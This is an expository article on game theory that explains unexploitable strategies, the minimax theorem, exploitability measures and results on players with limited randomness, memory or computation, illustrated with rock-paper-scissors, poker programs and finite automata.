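# Unexploitable strategies in games, and whether more capable agents converge on them

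## Games, strategies and best responses

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. Examples include poker, chess, auctions, arms races and price wars. A strategy is exploitable if an opponent who understood it could push its user's result below what perfect play would have secured; otherwise it is unexploitable. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed the theory for two players with exactly opposed interests, and Nash extended its central idea, equilibrium, to any number of players with any mixture of interests in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951).

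The subject raises two questions. The first is what it means to be unexploitable, especially when a game has more than two players, or players whose interests partly coincide, or players who can't work out perfect play. The second is whether agents, either people or computer programs, become unexploitable as they become more capable. A better player isn't always harder to exploit, even in a game as small as rock-paper-scissors.

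### Players, payoffs and strategies

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions each can take, and a payoff for each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player. In rock-paper-scissors, two players each pick a gesture at the same time. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. The table below shows the payoffs from *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013), which count a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

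| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| **Paper** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Scissors** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

A strategy is a plan that specifies what a player will do in every situation that could come up. In a single round of rock-paper-scissors, it is just a way of choosing one gesture. In chess, it includes a reply to every position the player might face. Nobody could write such a plan down, but the definition still applies. A pure strategy never randomizes, while a mixed strategy chooses among pure strategies with set probabilities, such as one third each for rock, paper and scissors. Mixed strategies are also common outside children's games. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, give the examples of an inspector who audits at random and a poker player who sometimes bluffs.

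When a player randomizes, the result of any single round depends on luck, so game theorists judge strategies by expected payoff, the average result over very many repetitions. It equals the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability.

Take a player who always plays rock. An opponent who always plays paper wins every round, so the rock player's expected payoff is −1 per round, or −1,000 over a thousand rounds. Now take a player who uses the equal mix. If the opponent plays rock, the mixer draws a third of the time (rock), wins a third of the time (paper) and loses a third of the time (scissors):

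(1/3 × 0) + (1/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −1) = 0

The expected payoff is also zero if the opponent plays paper or scissors. An opponent who switches between gestures, by any rule, only averages these zeros, so the equal mix averages zero against any opponent. This holds even if the opponent knows the mix, because knowing the probabilities doesn't help them guess the next draw.

A player using the equal mix has to choose each move truly at random. In 1999 the computer scientist Darse Billings organised a rock-paper-scissors contest for programs, and one entrant, Tim Dierks, wrote a program that reverse-engineered the contest software's random-number generator. Billings (1999), in *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, reported that it scored 100% against the supposedly random player. The equal mix was still unexploitable, but the program meant to play it produced a predictable sequence. People are also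 poor at producing random behavior, as *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* points out, and participants in the laboratory study *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors* (2016) played rock too often.

### Best responses and equilibrium

A best response is a strategy that earns the most possible against given strategies of the other players. Suppose an opponent has played rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times in a hundred rounds, an example from *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023). If those frequencies are the opponent's true probabilities, the three gestures have these expected payoffs per round:

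- Rock: 0.15 − 0.60 = −0.45
- Paper: 0.25 − 0.15 = +0.10
- Scissors: 0.60 − 0.25 = +0.35

Scissors is the best response, and it earns 35 points per hundred rounds, while the equal mix would earn nothing. A best response depends on the opponent's whole strategy, including any pattern in the order of moves. An opponent who rotates through rock, paper and scissors plays each one a third of the time, just as the equal mixer does, but the rotation is a pure strategy, and anyone who spots it can win every round.

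The best response in the example was pure, and Neller and Lanctot note that there is always a pure best response to a mixed strategy. This is because a mixture earns the weighted average of what its pure strategies earn, and an average can't exceed its largest item. So against an opponent whose strategy is known and fixed, randomizing never earns more than the best pure strategy. Players randomize because the opponent may be looking for a best response to them.

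A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. Holt and Roth test for it by asking whether any player would want to reconsider if all players announced their strategies at once. In rock-paper-scissors, no pair of pure strategies passes this test. If one player announces rock and the other paper, the first will want to change to scissors. If both announce rock, both will want to change to paper. But if both announce the equal mix, neither can gain by changing, because every strategy earns zero on average against it.

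In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock is a best response to an opponent who plays all three moves with equal probability, so a player certain of facing such an opponent would have no particular reason to mix. Mixing equally protects the player if that certainty is misplaced. In a game between two players with opposed interests, each player's equilibrium strategy gives this protection whatever the other player does, which is why *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) calls it perfect defence.

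The value of the game is the expected payoff that perfect play guarantees. The minimax theorem ensures that this value exists, and in rock-paper-scissors it is zero. A strategy is unexploitable if it guarantees an expected payoff of at least the value against every opponent. A strategy's exploitability is how far its worst-case expected payoff falls below the value. In rock-paper-scissors, the equal mix has an exploitability of 0 per round, the 25/60/15 mix has 0.35, and always playing rock has 1, the highest possible in this game.

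### Opposed or shared interests, open or hidden information

Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains, the other loses. Most dealings between people are general-sum games, in which both sides can gain or lose together. Neller and Lanctot use the standard example of a couple choosing an evening out. Monica prefers a movie and Gary prefers football, but both would rather be together than apart. If both go to the movie, Monica gets 2 and Gary gets 1; if both go to the football game, Monica gets 1 and Gary gets 2; if they go separately, both get 0.

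Both joint outings pass the announcement test, so both are equilibria. There is a third, in which both players randomize. Suppose Monica plays her part in the movie equilibrium while Gary plays his part in the football equilibrium. Each has chosen an equilibrium strategy, but each ends up alone with nothing, so equilibrium strategies don't protect players here as they do in rock-paper-scissors. It's also less clear what exploitation would mean, because Gary gains nothing when Monica does badly. An equilibrium can even be bad for everyone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, as Holt and Roth describe it, each player's best reply to either choice is to defect, though both would earn more if both cooperated. For these reasons, the definition of "unexploitable" given above is meant for two-player zero-sum games, and other settings need other definitions.

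Games also differ in what the players can see. Chess and Go have perfect information, because both players can see the whole position. Poker has imperfect information, because something relevant is hidden from each player, in this case the opponent's cards. Rock-paper-scissors also has imperfect information, though the only thing hidden is the gesture the other player is making at that moment.

Hidden information changes what good play requires. A poker player who bets heavily only with strong cards reveals them, and an observant opponent will fold. To avoid this, the player must also bet heavily with some weak hands. A chess player has no cards to conceal and can concentrate on finding a good move. AlphaZero reached the top level in chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by training against itself, a method called self-play, but as Schmid and colleagues point out, it could not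 play poker. The first poker programs to surpass humans relied mainly on computing approximate Nash equilibria in advance.

### Average strength, worst-case safety and profit

"A good player" can mean a player who does well on average across a range of opponents, one who is hard to beat even for the worst possible opponent, or one who earns the most from the particular opponents at the table. These are easy to confuse, and a small example keeps them apart. Suppose a player will meet two opponents equally often, the 25/60/15 player from above and one who always plays rock. The expected payoffs per round are:

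| Strategy | Against 25/60/15 | Against always-rock | Average of the two | Worst case against anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | +0.10 | +1 | **+0.55** | −1 |
| Always scissors | **+0.35** | −1 | −0.325 | −1 |
| Equal mix | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

Of the strategies in the table, always playing paper has the best average, although scissors earns the most against the 25/60/15 player. Only the equal mix cannot be exploited. A player who could tell the two opponents apart would beat every row of the table by playing scissors against the 25/60/15 player and paper against the other, for an average of 0.675. That result would depend on identifying the opponents correctly.

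Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, measured the same differences on real programs. They had 43 programs from Billings's contests, some of them deliberately weak, play each other in matches of 1,000 rounds, so results could range from −1,000 to +1,000. They recorded each program's average result and its largest average loss to any one program in the pool, and scored simple fixed strategies in the same way.

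| Player | Average result | Heaviest loss within the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg (winner of the second contest) | +288 | 4 |
| PhasenBott | +232 | 112 |
| Shofar | +152 | 17 |
| Equal mix | 0 | 9 |
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |

PhasenBott averages 80 points more than Shofar, but its worst opponent beats it by more than six times as much as Shofar's worst opponent beats Shofar. The equal mix breaks even in expectation against every opponent (the 9 is an artefact of noisy estimates and an imperfect random-number generator). Billings had told his entrants not to bother submitting the random player, because it was bound to finish in the middle of the field. He distinguished "optimal" play from "maximal" play, which exploits an opponent's weaknesses and has to take risks to do so.

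Greenberg has a high average and almost no losses, but the last column only covers opponents in the pool. When Lanctot and colleagues trained new opponents against each program separately, the heaviest loss, averaged over all the programs, rose from 316 to 420. Figures like Greenberg's 4 are therefore lower limits on exploitability, since a program outside the pool might win by more.

Average strength can also change as the opponents in the pool change. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) describes a program that plays a version of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of shifting alliances, without communication. The paper treats results against human players as the most important measure, but warns that as more players copied the program's style, others might learn to exploit it, and a program that began well could end up doing badly. The researchers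 therefore also had experts play repeatedly against six copies of the program to look for weaknesses.

Whether capable agents become unexploitable is a question about their worst-case performance. The usual measures of ability, such as win rates, ratings and tournament places, measure average performance. The two can differ greatly. For example, Go programs stronger than any human have lost to opponents trained specifically to beat them. A high rating therefore doesn't show that an agent is unexploitable, and other evidence is needed. Mathematicians have proved when unexploitable strategies exist and what it takes to find them. Computer scientists have calculated near-perfect strategies for some games, measured how exploitable they remain, and trained adversaries (opponents built to beat one fixed player) against strong programs. Other researchers have compared novices with professionals,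 and weaker language models with stronger ones, to see who plays closer to equilibrium. There are also general arguments that a sufficiently capable agent would find and remove its own weaknesses, which need to be checked against the other evidence.

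## What is proved for two players with opposed interests

In 1928 John von Neumann proved that in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, each player has an unexploitable strategy. This is the minimax theorem. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to play each move with equal probability. That game treats both players alike, but the theorem also covers games that treat them differently.

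### A two-by-two game

Two players each choose one of two options at the same time. The table gives the row player's payoff, and the column player loses the same amount.

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| **First row** | 2 | −1 |
| **Second row** | −1 | 1 |

If the row player had to announce a choice first, the column player could answer any row with the column that makes the row player lose 1 point. If the column player had to go first, the second column would be the safer choice, and the row player would answer with the second row and win 1 point. So as long as neither player randomizes, going second rather than first improves a player's result by 2 points a round.

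Now let the row player choose the first row with probability p. The expected payoffs are:

- against the first column: 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1
- against the second column: −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p

The first expression rises with p and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal. This happens at p = 2/5, where both equal 1/5. The row player can announce these probabilities in advance and still average 1/5, whatever the column player does. The same calculation for the column player also gives a probability of 2/5 for the first column, which holds the row player's average to 1/5 whichever row they choose. Going second therefore no longer gives either player an advantage, even if they know the other's probabilities.

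| Row player's strategy | Against first column | Against second column | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always first row | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Always second row | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Even mix | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| First row with probability 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | **1/5** |

### The theorem and a short proof

Write u(x, y) for the row player's expected payoff when the row player uses the mixed strategy x and the column player uses y. Von Neumann proved that

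max over x of [ min over y of u(x, y) ] = v = min over y of [ max over x of u(x, y) ]

The left side is the highest expected payoff the row player can guarantee, and the right side is the lowest expected payoff the column player can hold the row player to. The theorem is that both equal the same number, v, called the value of the game. A strategy that guarantees the row player an expected payoff of at least v is a maximin strategy for the row player. A strategy that holds the row player to at most v is a maximin strategy for the column player, because the column player's payoff is −u.

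One direction of this equality is easy to prove. If both players use their maximin strategies, the row player gets at least the left side, L, and at most the right side, U, so L can't be larger than U. The harder part is showing that L and U are always equal. Von Neumann's original proof relied on a fixed-point theorem, but *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) gives a half-page proof by Loomis that needs much less mathematics and works by induction on the size of the game.

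With one row and one column there is only one possible payoff, so L = U. For a larger game, suppose the theorem holds for every smaller one. When the column player uses their maximin strategy, every row yields at most U. When the row player uses theirs, every column yields at least L. If every row yields exactly U and every column yields exactly L, then the payoff when both players use these strategies equals both U and L, so L = U.

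Otherwise, some row earns less than U (or some column yields more than L, in which case the same argument works with the players swapped). Deleting that row leaves a smaller game with a value, w, which is at most L because losing an option can't help the row player. If w were less than U, the column player could mix a little of their best strategy for the smaller game into their original one. This would push every remaining row below U, and if the amount were small enough, the deleted row would stay below U too. The column player would then hold the row player below U in the full game, but U is by definition the lowest limit the column player can guarantee. So w is at least U. Since w is also at most L, and L is at most U, all three are equal.

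A player can find a maximin strategy by solving a linear program, which maximizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. Such strategies can therefore be computed efficiently once the payoff table is written out. Voorneveld (2024), in *Von Neumann's minimax theorem through Fourier-Motzkin elimination*, gives another proof of the theorem by eliminating unknowns from inequalities one at a time. His proof also works with only rational numbers, so a game with whole-number payoffs always has maximin strategies whose probabilities are ordinary fractions. For example, a player could carry out the 2/5 mix above by drawing one of five numbered slips from a hat.

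### Equilibrium play and safe play coincide

A maximin strategy maximizes the payoff a player can guarantee, whatever the opponent does. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy while the other's stays the same. In a two-player zero-sum game, the maximin strategies are the same as the Nash equilibrium strategies.

If both players use maximin strategies, the row player gets exactly v. The row player can't get more by switching, because the column player's strategy caps every row at v, and by the same reasoning the column player can't push the payoff below v. So the pair is an equilibrium. Conversely, let w be the row player's payoff in any equilibrium. The column player can't lower this payoff by switching, so the row player's strategy guarantees w. The row player can't raise it by switching, so no row strategy can guarantee more than w. Hence w is the value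 and both strategies are maximin.

This makes equilibria interchangeable: any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. An example that von Stengel uses for another purpose illustrates this:

| | First column | Second column | Third column |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First row** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Second row** | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The value is 1, and the row player secures it by mixing evenly. The column player can hold the row player to 1 by always choosing the first column, by tossing a coin between the second and third, or by any mix of the two. It doesn't matter which of these the column player uses, and the players don't need to coordinate, unlike Monica and Gary, the couple choosing an evening out.

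The guarantee also doesn't depend on the opponent being rational, because the worst case covers everything the opponent could do. In the two-by-two game, the 2/5 mix averages 1/5 against an expert, a beginner or someone trying to lose. Rationality matters only for predicting that both players will play the equilibrium.

### Measuring exploitability

In symbols, for a row player's strategy x:

exploitability of x = v − min over y of u(x, y)

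The exploitability of the column player's strategy y is the most the row player could earn against y, minus v. Exploitability can't be negative for either player. In the two-by-two game, a row player who mixes evenly between the rows guarantees a payoff of 0 but could have guaranteed 1/5, so the even mix has an exploitability of 1/5. Always choosing the first row has an exploitability of 6/5.

Computing this directly requires the value, which researchers often don't know for a large game. A related measure avoids the problem by looking at a pair of strategies together. NashConv is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other stayed put. In a two-player zero-sum game the current payoff cancels out of the sum, leaving

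NashConv(x, y) = max over x′ of u(x′, y) − min over y′ of u(x, y′)

This difference is also called the duality gap, a term from linear programming. Subtracting v from the first term and adding it to the second leaves the total unchanged and shows that NashConv is the sum of the exploitabilities of x and y, so it is zero exactly when both strategies are unexploitable.

If both players in the two-by-two game mix evenly, the row player earns 1/4 on average. The row player could raise this to 1/2 by switching to the first row, or the column player could lower it to 0 by switching to the second column. Each player could therefore gain 1/4 by switching alone, and NashConv is 1/2. The exploitabilities are 1/5 for the row player and 3/10 for the column player. These also add up to 1/2, but the amount a player could gain by switching is a different quantity from either player's exploitability.

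Published exploitability figures need some care because researchers define the term differently. Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *ApproxED*, define it as NashConv. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for research on games, divides NashConv by the number of players, which halves it in a two-player game. Schmid and colleagues also use the halved version, as does *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026). The pair of even mixes therefore has an exploitability of 1/2 under the first definition and 1/4 under the second. The halved figure is an average over the two strategies, so one of them can be exploitable by up to twice that amount.

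### What an unexploitable player can expect

An unexploitable player doesn't necessarily win. In the two-by-two game, the column player loses 1/5 a round even with perfect play. Karlin and Peres's textbook *Game Theory, Alive* gives another example, in which a submarine hides on two adjacent squares of a three-by-three grid and a bomber attacks one square. Every hiding place includes exactly one of the four squares in the middle of a side, so a bomber who picks one of those four at random hits a quarter of the time, wherever the submarine is. The best the submarine can do is hold the hit rate to a quarter, by choosing at random among the eight hiding places that avoid the center.

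If a game treats both players alike, as rock-paper-scissors does, its value is zero. An unexploitable player then at least breaks even on average against anyone. The same is true of two-player poker if the players swap seats after each hand, because any advantage of position cancels out over each pair of hands.

Unexploitable players can also earn much less than they could against a weak opponent. Against a column player who always picks the first column, the 2/5 equilibrium mix earns 1/5 a round, while the best response, always playing the first row, earns 2. The even mix earns 1/2 here, more than the equilibrium, although it is exploitable. In the submarine game, if the submarine always covers the center, a bomber who aims there hits every time, but one who plays the equilibrium strategy hits only a quarter of the time.

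Every action that an equilibrium strategy uses must have the same expected payoff against an equilibrium opponent, since otherwise the player would shift probability towards the better ones. A player who uses those actions in the wrong proportions therefore does no worse against an equilibrium opponent than one who uses them in the right proportions.

However, they can profit from actions that are never played in equilibrium. *Equilibrium Computation in Games*, a set of lecture slides by von Stengel, uses a penalty kick as an example. The payoff is the chance of a goal. The last row of the table below shows the striker's equilibrium strategy.

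| Striker | Keeper dives left | Keeper waits | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoots left | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| Shoots right | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Shoots right one time in three | 67% | 67% | 80% |

The keeper's equilibrium strategy mixes diving left and waiting. A keeper who mixes these two in the wrong proportions concedes no more goals against this striker, but one who dives right concedes 80% of the time. More generally, an action that appears in no equilibrium strategy must do worse than an equilibrium strategy against at least one of the opponent's equilibrium strategies. This follows from a theorem by Raghavan, quoted in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2016). How much an equilibrium player wins from weak opponents therefore depends on how many outright mistakes the game allows, and rock-paper-scissors allows none.

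The same fact makes an equilibrium opponent a poor test of exploitability. Against the column player's equilibrium strategy, a row player who always plays the first row earns 1/5 a round, the same as an unexploitable player, despite having an exploitability of 6/5. To tell the two players apart, someone has to look for a best response to each.

### Pure strategies in games of perfect information

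In chess, Go and other games of perfect information, players don't need to randomize. In a position one move from the end, the player to move can choose the best result. Once those positions have known results, the player to move one step earlier can choose among them in the same way, and so on back to the start. This gives each side a pure strategy that secures the value, provided that the rules stop the game from going on forever. In tic-tac-toe, the value is a draw. The argument also proves that chess and Go have such strategies, but working through every position to find them would take far too long.

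This reasoning does not depend on keeping the next move secret. A perfect chess player could publish a complete strategy without doing any worse, whereas a rock-paper-scissors player who published a pure strategy would lose every round to anyone who read it. So if a deterministic Go program falls short of the game's value against some opponent, it must have made a bad move in at least one position. Its predictability is not a weakness in itself, though it can help an opponent reach that position again.

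### What the guarantee depends on

The payoffs and rules in the calculation have to match the game actually being played, including who sees what. *Game Theory, Alive* gives an example in which a fair coin decides which of two payoff tables applies, and only the row player sees the coin:

| | Heads, left | Heads, right | Tails, left | Tails, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First row** | 8 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
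| **Second row** | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 |

The first row is always better after heads, and the second row is always better after tails. If the players choose simultaneously, picking the better row guarantees the row player an average of 6. But if the column player sees the chosen row before choosing, that row reveals how the coin landed, and the same strategy averages only 3. The row player would then do better by ignoring the coin and always playing the second row, which averages 5. So a strategy that is unexploitable in one game can be badly exploitable in another that differs only in what the opponent sees.

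The player also needs private randomness, which the supposedly random player in Billings's contest lacked. If the column player in the two-by-two game could predict each draw, the row player would lose 1 every round instead of averaging a gain of 1/5. Games in which players have limited randomness require a separate theory.

Expected payoffs must also be what the players care about. When both sides in the two-by-two game play perfectly, the row player comes out ahead in the long run but still loses an average of 12 rounds out of 25. If a short losing streak would ruin a player, the payoffs must reflect that, and the safe strategy may change. The penalty kick avoids this problem because its payoffs are already chances of scoring.

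Finally, the proof works only if the number of strategies is finite. In 1945, Abraham Wald described a game in which two players each name a whole number and the player with the larger number wins 1 from the other. Whatever mixed strategy the first player announces, the second can name a number so large that the first will almost never match or exceed it. Each player can guarantee only that they won't lose more than 1, which is already the most they can lose. The game has no value, so there is no baseline for measuring exploitability.

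A game can also lack a value when the players choose from a bounded range of numbers. In 1957 Sion and Wolfe published an example in which the first player chooses a number x between 0 and 1 and the second chooses a number y in the same range. The first player loses 1 if y is greater than x but less than x + 1/2, gets 0 if y equals either x or x + 1/2, and wins 1 otherwise. The game represents a contest over two battlefields in which each side divides one unit of force between them and the second player has an extra half unit fixed in place on one of them.

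The first player can guarantee 1/3 by choosing 0, 1/2 or 1 with equal probability, and can't guarantee more. The second player can limit the first to 3/7 by choosing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and can't limit them to less. Whichever player learns the other's probabilities before choosing gains the difference of 2/21. This gap exists partly because both players want to choose a number just below 1/2 and slightly above the other's, and there is no largest number below 1/2.

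Restricting the players to a finite grid of numbers restores a value, but Aspect and Ewerhart, in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, found that the value depends on the grid. Dividing the interval into an even number of equal steps (at least four) gives 2/5. With an odd number (at least five), the value is 3/7, or from 1/3 to 1/2 among the variants they tried, depending on how the payoffs near the boundary are adjusted. Making the grid finer doesn't remove these differences.

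In *All Games Have Equilibria*, Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026) instead widened the definition of a mixed strategy. Their strategies can place probability "just below 1/2" without placing it on any particular number, and with them every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium. But the Sion–Wolfe game then has equilibria worth 2/5 and 1/3 to the first player, depending on which player can get closer to 1/2. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe conclude that it is a mistake to expect every zero-sum game to have a single value. When a game has no single value, the existence of an equilibrium does not determine how much an unexploitable player should be able to secure.

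These cases cannot arise when payoffs are continuous and both players choose from an interval like 0 to 1, because a small change in either choice then makes only a small difference to the result. They also cannot arise in games with a finite number of possible plans, such as chess with rules that end every game, or a hand of poker played with whole chips.

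## What is proved for players with limited memory, computing power or randomness

The minimax theorem shows that an unexploitable strategy exists, but playing it may take more randomness, memory or computing power than a player has. Economists and computer scientists have worked out how well a player with these limits can still avoid being exploited. Most of their results concern games repeated over many rounds, where an opponent has time to find a pattern in the player's moves.

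### Predicting a player who has few random bits

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One player wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. The game's value is zero, and the only unexploitable strategy is to toss a fair coin in every round. Over 1,000 rounds this takes 1,000 random bits, one per toss.

Suppose a player tosses 20 coins in advance and uses a known procedure to turn the results, called the seed, into 1,000 moves. There are 2^20 possible seeds, about a million. An opponent with unlimited computing power can work out the moves each seed would produce. In every round, the opponent predicts the move that most of the remaining seeds produce, then discards the seeds that the actual move rules out. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining seeds, so after 20 mistakes only the true seed is left. The opponent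 therefore wins at least 980 of the 1,000 rounds, whatever the procedure.

The opponent does even better on average. Budinich and Fortnow (2011) proved in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* that this method wins by an expected margin of at least n − k points over n rounds against a k-bit seed. With a 20-bit seed and 1,000 rounds, that is 980 points, or 990 wins and 10 losses. If the remaining seeds split evenly between the two moves, each player is equally likely to win the round, but the result rules out half the seeds. If they split unevenly, the opponent is more likely to win. Each secret bit can therefore make at most one round fair, so no procedure for stretching the seed does better than using the 20 tosses in 20 rounds and being predictable in the other 980.

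In a near-equilibrium, neither player can gain more than γ a round by switching strategies. Budinich and Fortnow also found that, when both players have the same number of random bits, a near-equilibrium over n rounds exists if and only if each player has at least n(1 − γ) bits. For 1,000 rounds and γ = 0.1, each player needs at least 900 bits.

*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) extended this to every two-player zero-sum game whose equilibrium requires randomizing. If equilibrium play takes at least β bits of randomness in a single round, it takes at least βn bits over n rounds. For rock-paper-scissors, β is about 1.58, so a thousand rounds take about 1,585 bits. A player who falls short by a fixed fraction loses at least a fixed amount per round, on average, to an unlimited opponent. But in some games where the players' interests partly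 align, a few random bits can be enough for any number of rounds, because the players can hold each other to a predictable pattern by threatening to punish departures from it.

### Pseudorandom sequences

A computer can easily check a million seeds, but a 256-bit seed has about 10^77 possible values, far too many to try. A player who uses one may be safe in practice, provided that the procedure for stretching the seed gives an opponent no faster way to predict the player's moves.

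Many common ways of generating random numbers produce output that an opponent can predict. Python's default generator, the Mersenne Twister, doesn't repeat until it has produced 2^19937 − 1 numbers, and its output looks random to ordinary statistical tests. But anyone who sees 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs can reconstruct its internal state and predict all later output, as the security company Trail of Bits explains in *CSAW CTF Crypto Challenge* (2018). In the rock-paper-scissors contest where one program cracked the random player, Billings required entrants who wrote their own generators to use a fixed seed so that he could reproduce the results. A fixed seed contains no secret bits, so anyone with the code can compute every number in advance.

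A cryptographically secure pseudorandom generator is designed to have no such shortcut. Given any initial stretch of its output, no efficient program can guess the next bit with probability noticeably above one half. "Efficient" here means that the running time is polynomial, growing no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Exploiting a player who uses such a generator in matching pennies is at least as hard as breaking the generator, because an efficient opponent who wins by a noticeable margin must, in at least one round, predict the next bit noticeably better than chance.

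Secure generators exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since recovering the primes from their product seems hard, but nobody has proved that any one-way function exists. Budinich and Fortnow showed that safety with little randomness depends on this question. One-way functions exist if and only if, for every δ > 0 and k > 0 and all sufficiently large n, two players limited to polynomial running time have strategies for n rounds that use at most n^δ random bits each and from which neither player can gain more than n^−k a round by switching.

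Hubáček and colleagues proved a similar dependence for other zero-sum games. A polynomial-time player can average more than the value against any polynomial-time opponent whose supply of random bits grows more slowly than the number of rounds, if two other conditions hold. No pure strategy in the single-round game may be at least as good as all the others against everything the opponent could do, and there must be no "almost one-way" functions, which only need to be hard to reverse at infinitely many input lengths.

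But the gain may be tiny. In the proof, the player learns enough about the seed to predict one round and plays safely in the rest, so the average gain is a constant divided by n. Hubáček and colleagues did not settle whether an efficient player could win a fixed amount per round, as a player with unlimited computing power can.

### How much larger a machine must be to exploit a smaller one

Another approach is to limit what a player can remember by modeling the player as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the current state and the opponent's move together determine the next state. "Show heads until the opponent shows tails, then show tails forever" takes two states.

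Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, studied zero-sum games repeated forever between a machine with n states and a machine with m. Each player can choose a machine at random before the game, but the machines don't randomize during it, and the payoff is the long-run average per round. Ben-Porath proved that as n grows, the player with the n-state machine can secure an amount approaching the value if log m becomes negligible compared with n. Even an opponent with n^100 states therefore gains no advantage from its extra states in the limit.

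The smaller player achieves this by drawing n moves at random from the equilibrium mix and building a machine, with one state per move, that repeats the sequence forever. At the start of each pass through the sequence, the larger machine is in one of its m states, and that state fixes how it will respond to any sequence of moves. For a given starting state, the chance that a random sequence does noticeably worse than the value shrinks exponentially as n grows. Allowing for all m starting states multiplies this chance by at most m, so it stays small unless m is exponential in n.

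An exponentially larger machine can exploit the smaller one. Ben-Porath constructed a single machine with about e^(cn ln n) states, where c is a constant. It narrows down which n-state machine it is facing from that machine's moves, then plays a best response forever. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* reduced the number of states needed in matching pennies to slightly more than 2^n, if the larger player can choose a machine at random. Neyman and Spencer's *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (2008) examined machines just below that size.

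| States in the larger machine | Smaller player's average payoff in matching pennies, for large n |
|---|---|
| n^100, or any other fixed power of n | close to 0 |
| 1.999^n | close to −1 but above it |
| 2.001^n | approaches −1 |

Neyman and Spencer left open how much the larger player can win at intermediate sizes such as 1.5^n. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) showed that a single machine whose number of states is 2^n times some polynomial in n can beat every n-state machine in all but finitely many rounds. No machine with substantially fewer than 2^n states can do this.

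The requirement for exponentially more states is weaker protection than it sounds, because a machine with m states has only log₂ m bits of working memory, so 2^n states amount to n bits. If the smaller player repeats a sequence of a million moves, an opponent can record the first pass in a million bits, about 125 kilobytes, and win every round after that. The smaller machine's list of moves takes up just as much storage, but a count of states leaves it out because it is a fixed part of the machine's design. In effect, Ben-Porath's theorem protects a repeated random sequence from opponents whose working memory is much shorter than the sequence.

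Exploitation also takes time. An opponent with unlimited memory can predict an n-state machine in nearly every round if the match is much longer than n log n rounds. Neyman conjectured that in matches much shorter than that, even this opponent gains almost nothing per round.

These results depend on the rule that machines can't randomize during play. As Neyman points out, the zero-sum theory becomes trivial without this rule. For example, a one-state machine that tosses a fair coin each round is unexploitable in matching pennies, no matter how large the opposing machine is.

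### When randomizing has a price

Players may be able to randomize but lose some payoff by doing so. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, model this by having each player choose a program. A player's overall payoff depends on the result of the game and on the complexity of the programs, which can include their running time or use of randomness.

In their version of rock-paper-scissors, a player loses 1 point for using a program that always plays the same gesture and 2 points for using one that randomizes. This game has no Nash equilibrium. A player who randomizes could switch to the best single gesture against the opponent's strategy, which would earn at least as much in the game and reduce the penalty by 1 point, so neither player can be randomizing in equilibrium. Two fixed gestures are not an equilibrium either, just as in the ordinary game. The same argument works for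 any extra penalty for randomizing, however small.

A small extra penalty for randomizing matters little in practice. Suppose randomizing lowers a player's payoff by 0.01 compared with playing a fixed gesture. If both players use the equal mix, each could gain only 0.01 by switching. The equal mix also still has the best worst case, a loss of 0.01 compared with 1 for any fixed gesture, leaving aside the penalty common to both strategies. With the extra penalty of 1 in Halpern and Pass's example, the worst cases are equal. Neither player receives what the other loses to these penalties, so the game is no longer zero-sum, and the safest strategy doesn't have to be part of an equilibrium.

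An equilibrium can fail to exist even when randomness is not penalized directly. Halpern and Pass also consider rock-paper-scissors players who can randomize only by tossing fair coins and whose first 10,000 steps of computation carry no penalty. A program that tosses at most T coins can produce only probabilities that are whole numbers divided by 2^T, so it cannot play each gesture with probability exactly one third. A player could toss two coins, assign a gesture to three of the four results and toss again after the fourth, but this might take more than 10,000 steps. Giving up and playing rock after 10,000 tails brings the probabilities extremely close to one third, so the game has a near-equilibrium but no exact one.

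Halpern and Pass proved that an equilibrium exists even if players are penalized for computation, and more for some programs than for others, as long as they choose from a finite set of deterministic programs and can randomize among them without penalty. The game must also be computable and have finitely many possible states of private information.

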